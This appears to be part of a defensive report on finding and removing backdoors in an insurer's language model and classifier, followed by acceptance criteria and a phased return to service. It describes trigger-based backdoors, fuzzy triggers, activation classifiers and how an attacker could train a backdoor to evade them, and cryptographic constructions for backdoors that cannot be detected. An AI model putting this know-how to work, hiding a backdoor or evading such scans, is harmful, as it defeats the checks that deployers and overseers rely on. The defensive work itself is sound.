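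A test by other researchers suggests that broader triggers are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was about the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers tested the scanner's premise but not its full procedure, which prompts the model differently.

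The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Harmless instructions, such as a request to answer in Spanish, also change a model's behavior, so a search for everything that changes it would produce many false alarms. Microsoft's results show that the claim is too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, but it is more persuasive for subtle backdoors, where a scanner has to distinguish malicious behavior from the many conditional behaviors that users want.

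Backdoors can respond to approximate versions of their triggers, which makes the triggers easier to find. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also activate the backdoors it studied. Testers should therefore try variations of any suspected phrase. An attacker can make this less effective by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

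How far a clean scan should reassure the insurer depends on the backdoor it fears. Suppose an analyst thinks that a model has a 10% chance of containing one and that the scanner never raises false alarms. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors, the chance after a clean scan is

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%.

If it detects only 20%, the chance is still about 8.2%.

### Looking inside the weights

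Analysts can also look for a backdoor in a model's internal calculations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on these calculations recognized when test models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The classifiers worked without information about the trigger. However, an attacker who knows the classifier could train a backdoor to avoid it, and the result may not hold for other model families.

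The weights don't necessarily contain a separate backdoor mechanism that an analyst can find and remove. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages. It compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for normal language choice. The two lists shared between three and six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43), so removing the trigger's heads could also damage the model's normal use of language.

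### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider a company that lets someone else train its classifier. They prove that even better tests can't always detect a backdoor in that classifier.

The first result uses digital signatures. Let f be an honest classifier, and divide each input x into a message m and a few details s that hardly matter to the classification. The dishonest trainer supplies a classifier f* that works as follows:

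f*(x) = the opposite of f(x) if s is a valid signature of m, and f(x) otherwise.

The trainer has the secret key and can alter s in any input to reverse the answer. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which f* and f differ. If forging signatures is infeasible, no practical number of queries will expose the backdoor. This result covers testers who can only query the model, but someone who reads its internals might notice the signature check.

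The second result holds even when the tester has everything, including the architecture, weights and training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. These models first transform the input with randomly chosen calculations and then learn from the results. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

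Both proofs depend on such cryptographic assumptions and on testers having realistic amounts of computing time. They rule out a general test that certifies any classifier from an untrusted trainer as clean. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner finds some simple ones. They also don't prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a large language model from someone who has its weights.

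The insurer trains its own classifier, so it can deny an attacker the control that these proofs assume. It can freeze the code and data first, then take the random seed from a public source that no employee controls, such as a lottery draw held afterwards. The main remaining risks are then poisoned data and altered code, and data and code are both easier to check than finished weights.

### Acceptance criteria

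When the insurer approves a repaired component, it should record whether it is claiming "no attack found", which describes only the tests, or "rebuilt from verified inputs", which also describes where the component came from.

| Criterion | No attack found | Rebuilt from verified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source incomplete or unchecked | Every item predates day −2 in a trusted copy, or a reviewer has approved it |
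| Code, settings and starting weights | Match the versions in use | Match versions approved before day −2, or reviewed since |
| Construction | Existing file | New build on a clean server, with a recorded seed |
| Known attack | At least 42 varied attempts fail | The same, and none of the 60 false reports is in the data |
| Unknown attacks | Scans and behavior tests find nothing | The same |
| Main remaining doubt | The tests may have missed a backdoor | A reviewer may have approved poison, or the trusted copy may not be clean |
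| Suitable permissions | Narrow, with human approval of actions | Normal, after a trial period |

The new classifier can meet the second standard, but the supplier's language model can meet only the first because the insurer can't inspect its training data. If the model comes with its files, the insurer can at least scan them. With a hosted model, the insurer has to rely on the supplier's assurances and its own behavior tests. The tests may well find nothing, but the ticket tool should still require an employee's approval.

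### Returning to service

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and approval from management at important points. The insurer could keep the temporary arrangement for a week while the new classifier scores messages without blocking any, then use the classifier for 5% of the mail, and later for all of it. The assistant could return with document search alone, then start drafting tickets for employees to submit, and regain its memory last.

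Each step needs a rollback condition set in advance. For example, the insurer could return to the model of day −4 if the new classifier passes any of the 60 messages from the false reports, or if reviewers find more than ten unexplained disagreements in a day. In CoSAI's example of assigned duties, engineers are responsible for taking a model offline and the incident commander is accountable for it. Naming these people beforehand avoids an argument during the incident.

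Close monitoring should last at least until the suspect reports have left the 90-day window. The last of them dates from day 39, so the training run on day 129 can still include it. The day 136 model will be the first trained entirely on later reports. The insurer should keep the day −4 model until then for comparison. It should keep the evidence longer, in case analysts find an unauthorized write from before day −2 and have to move the boundary back.
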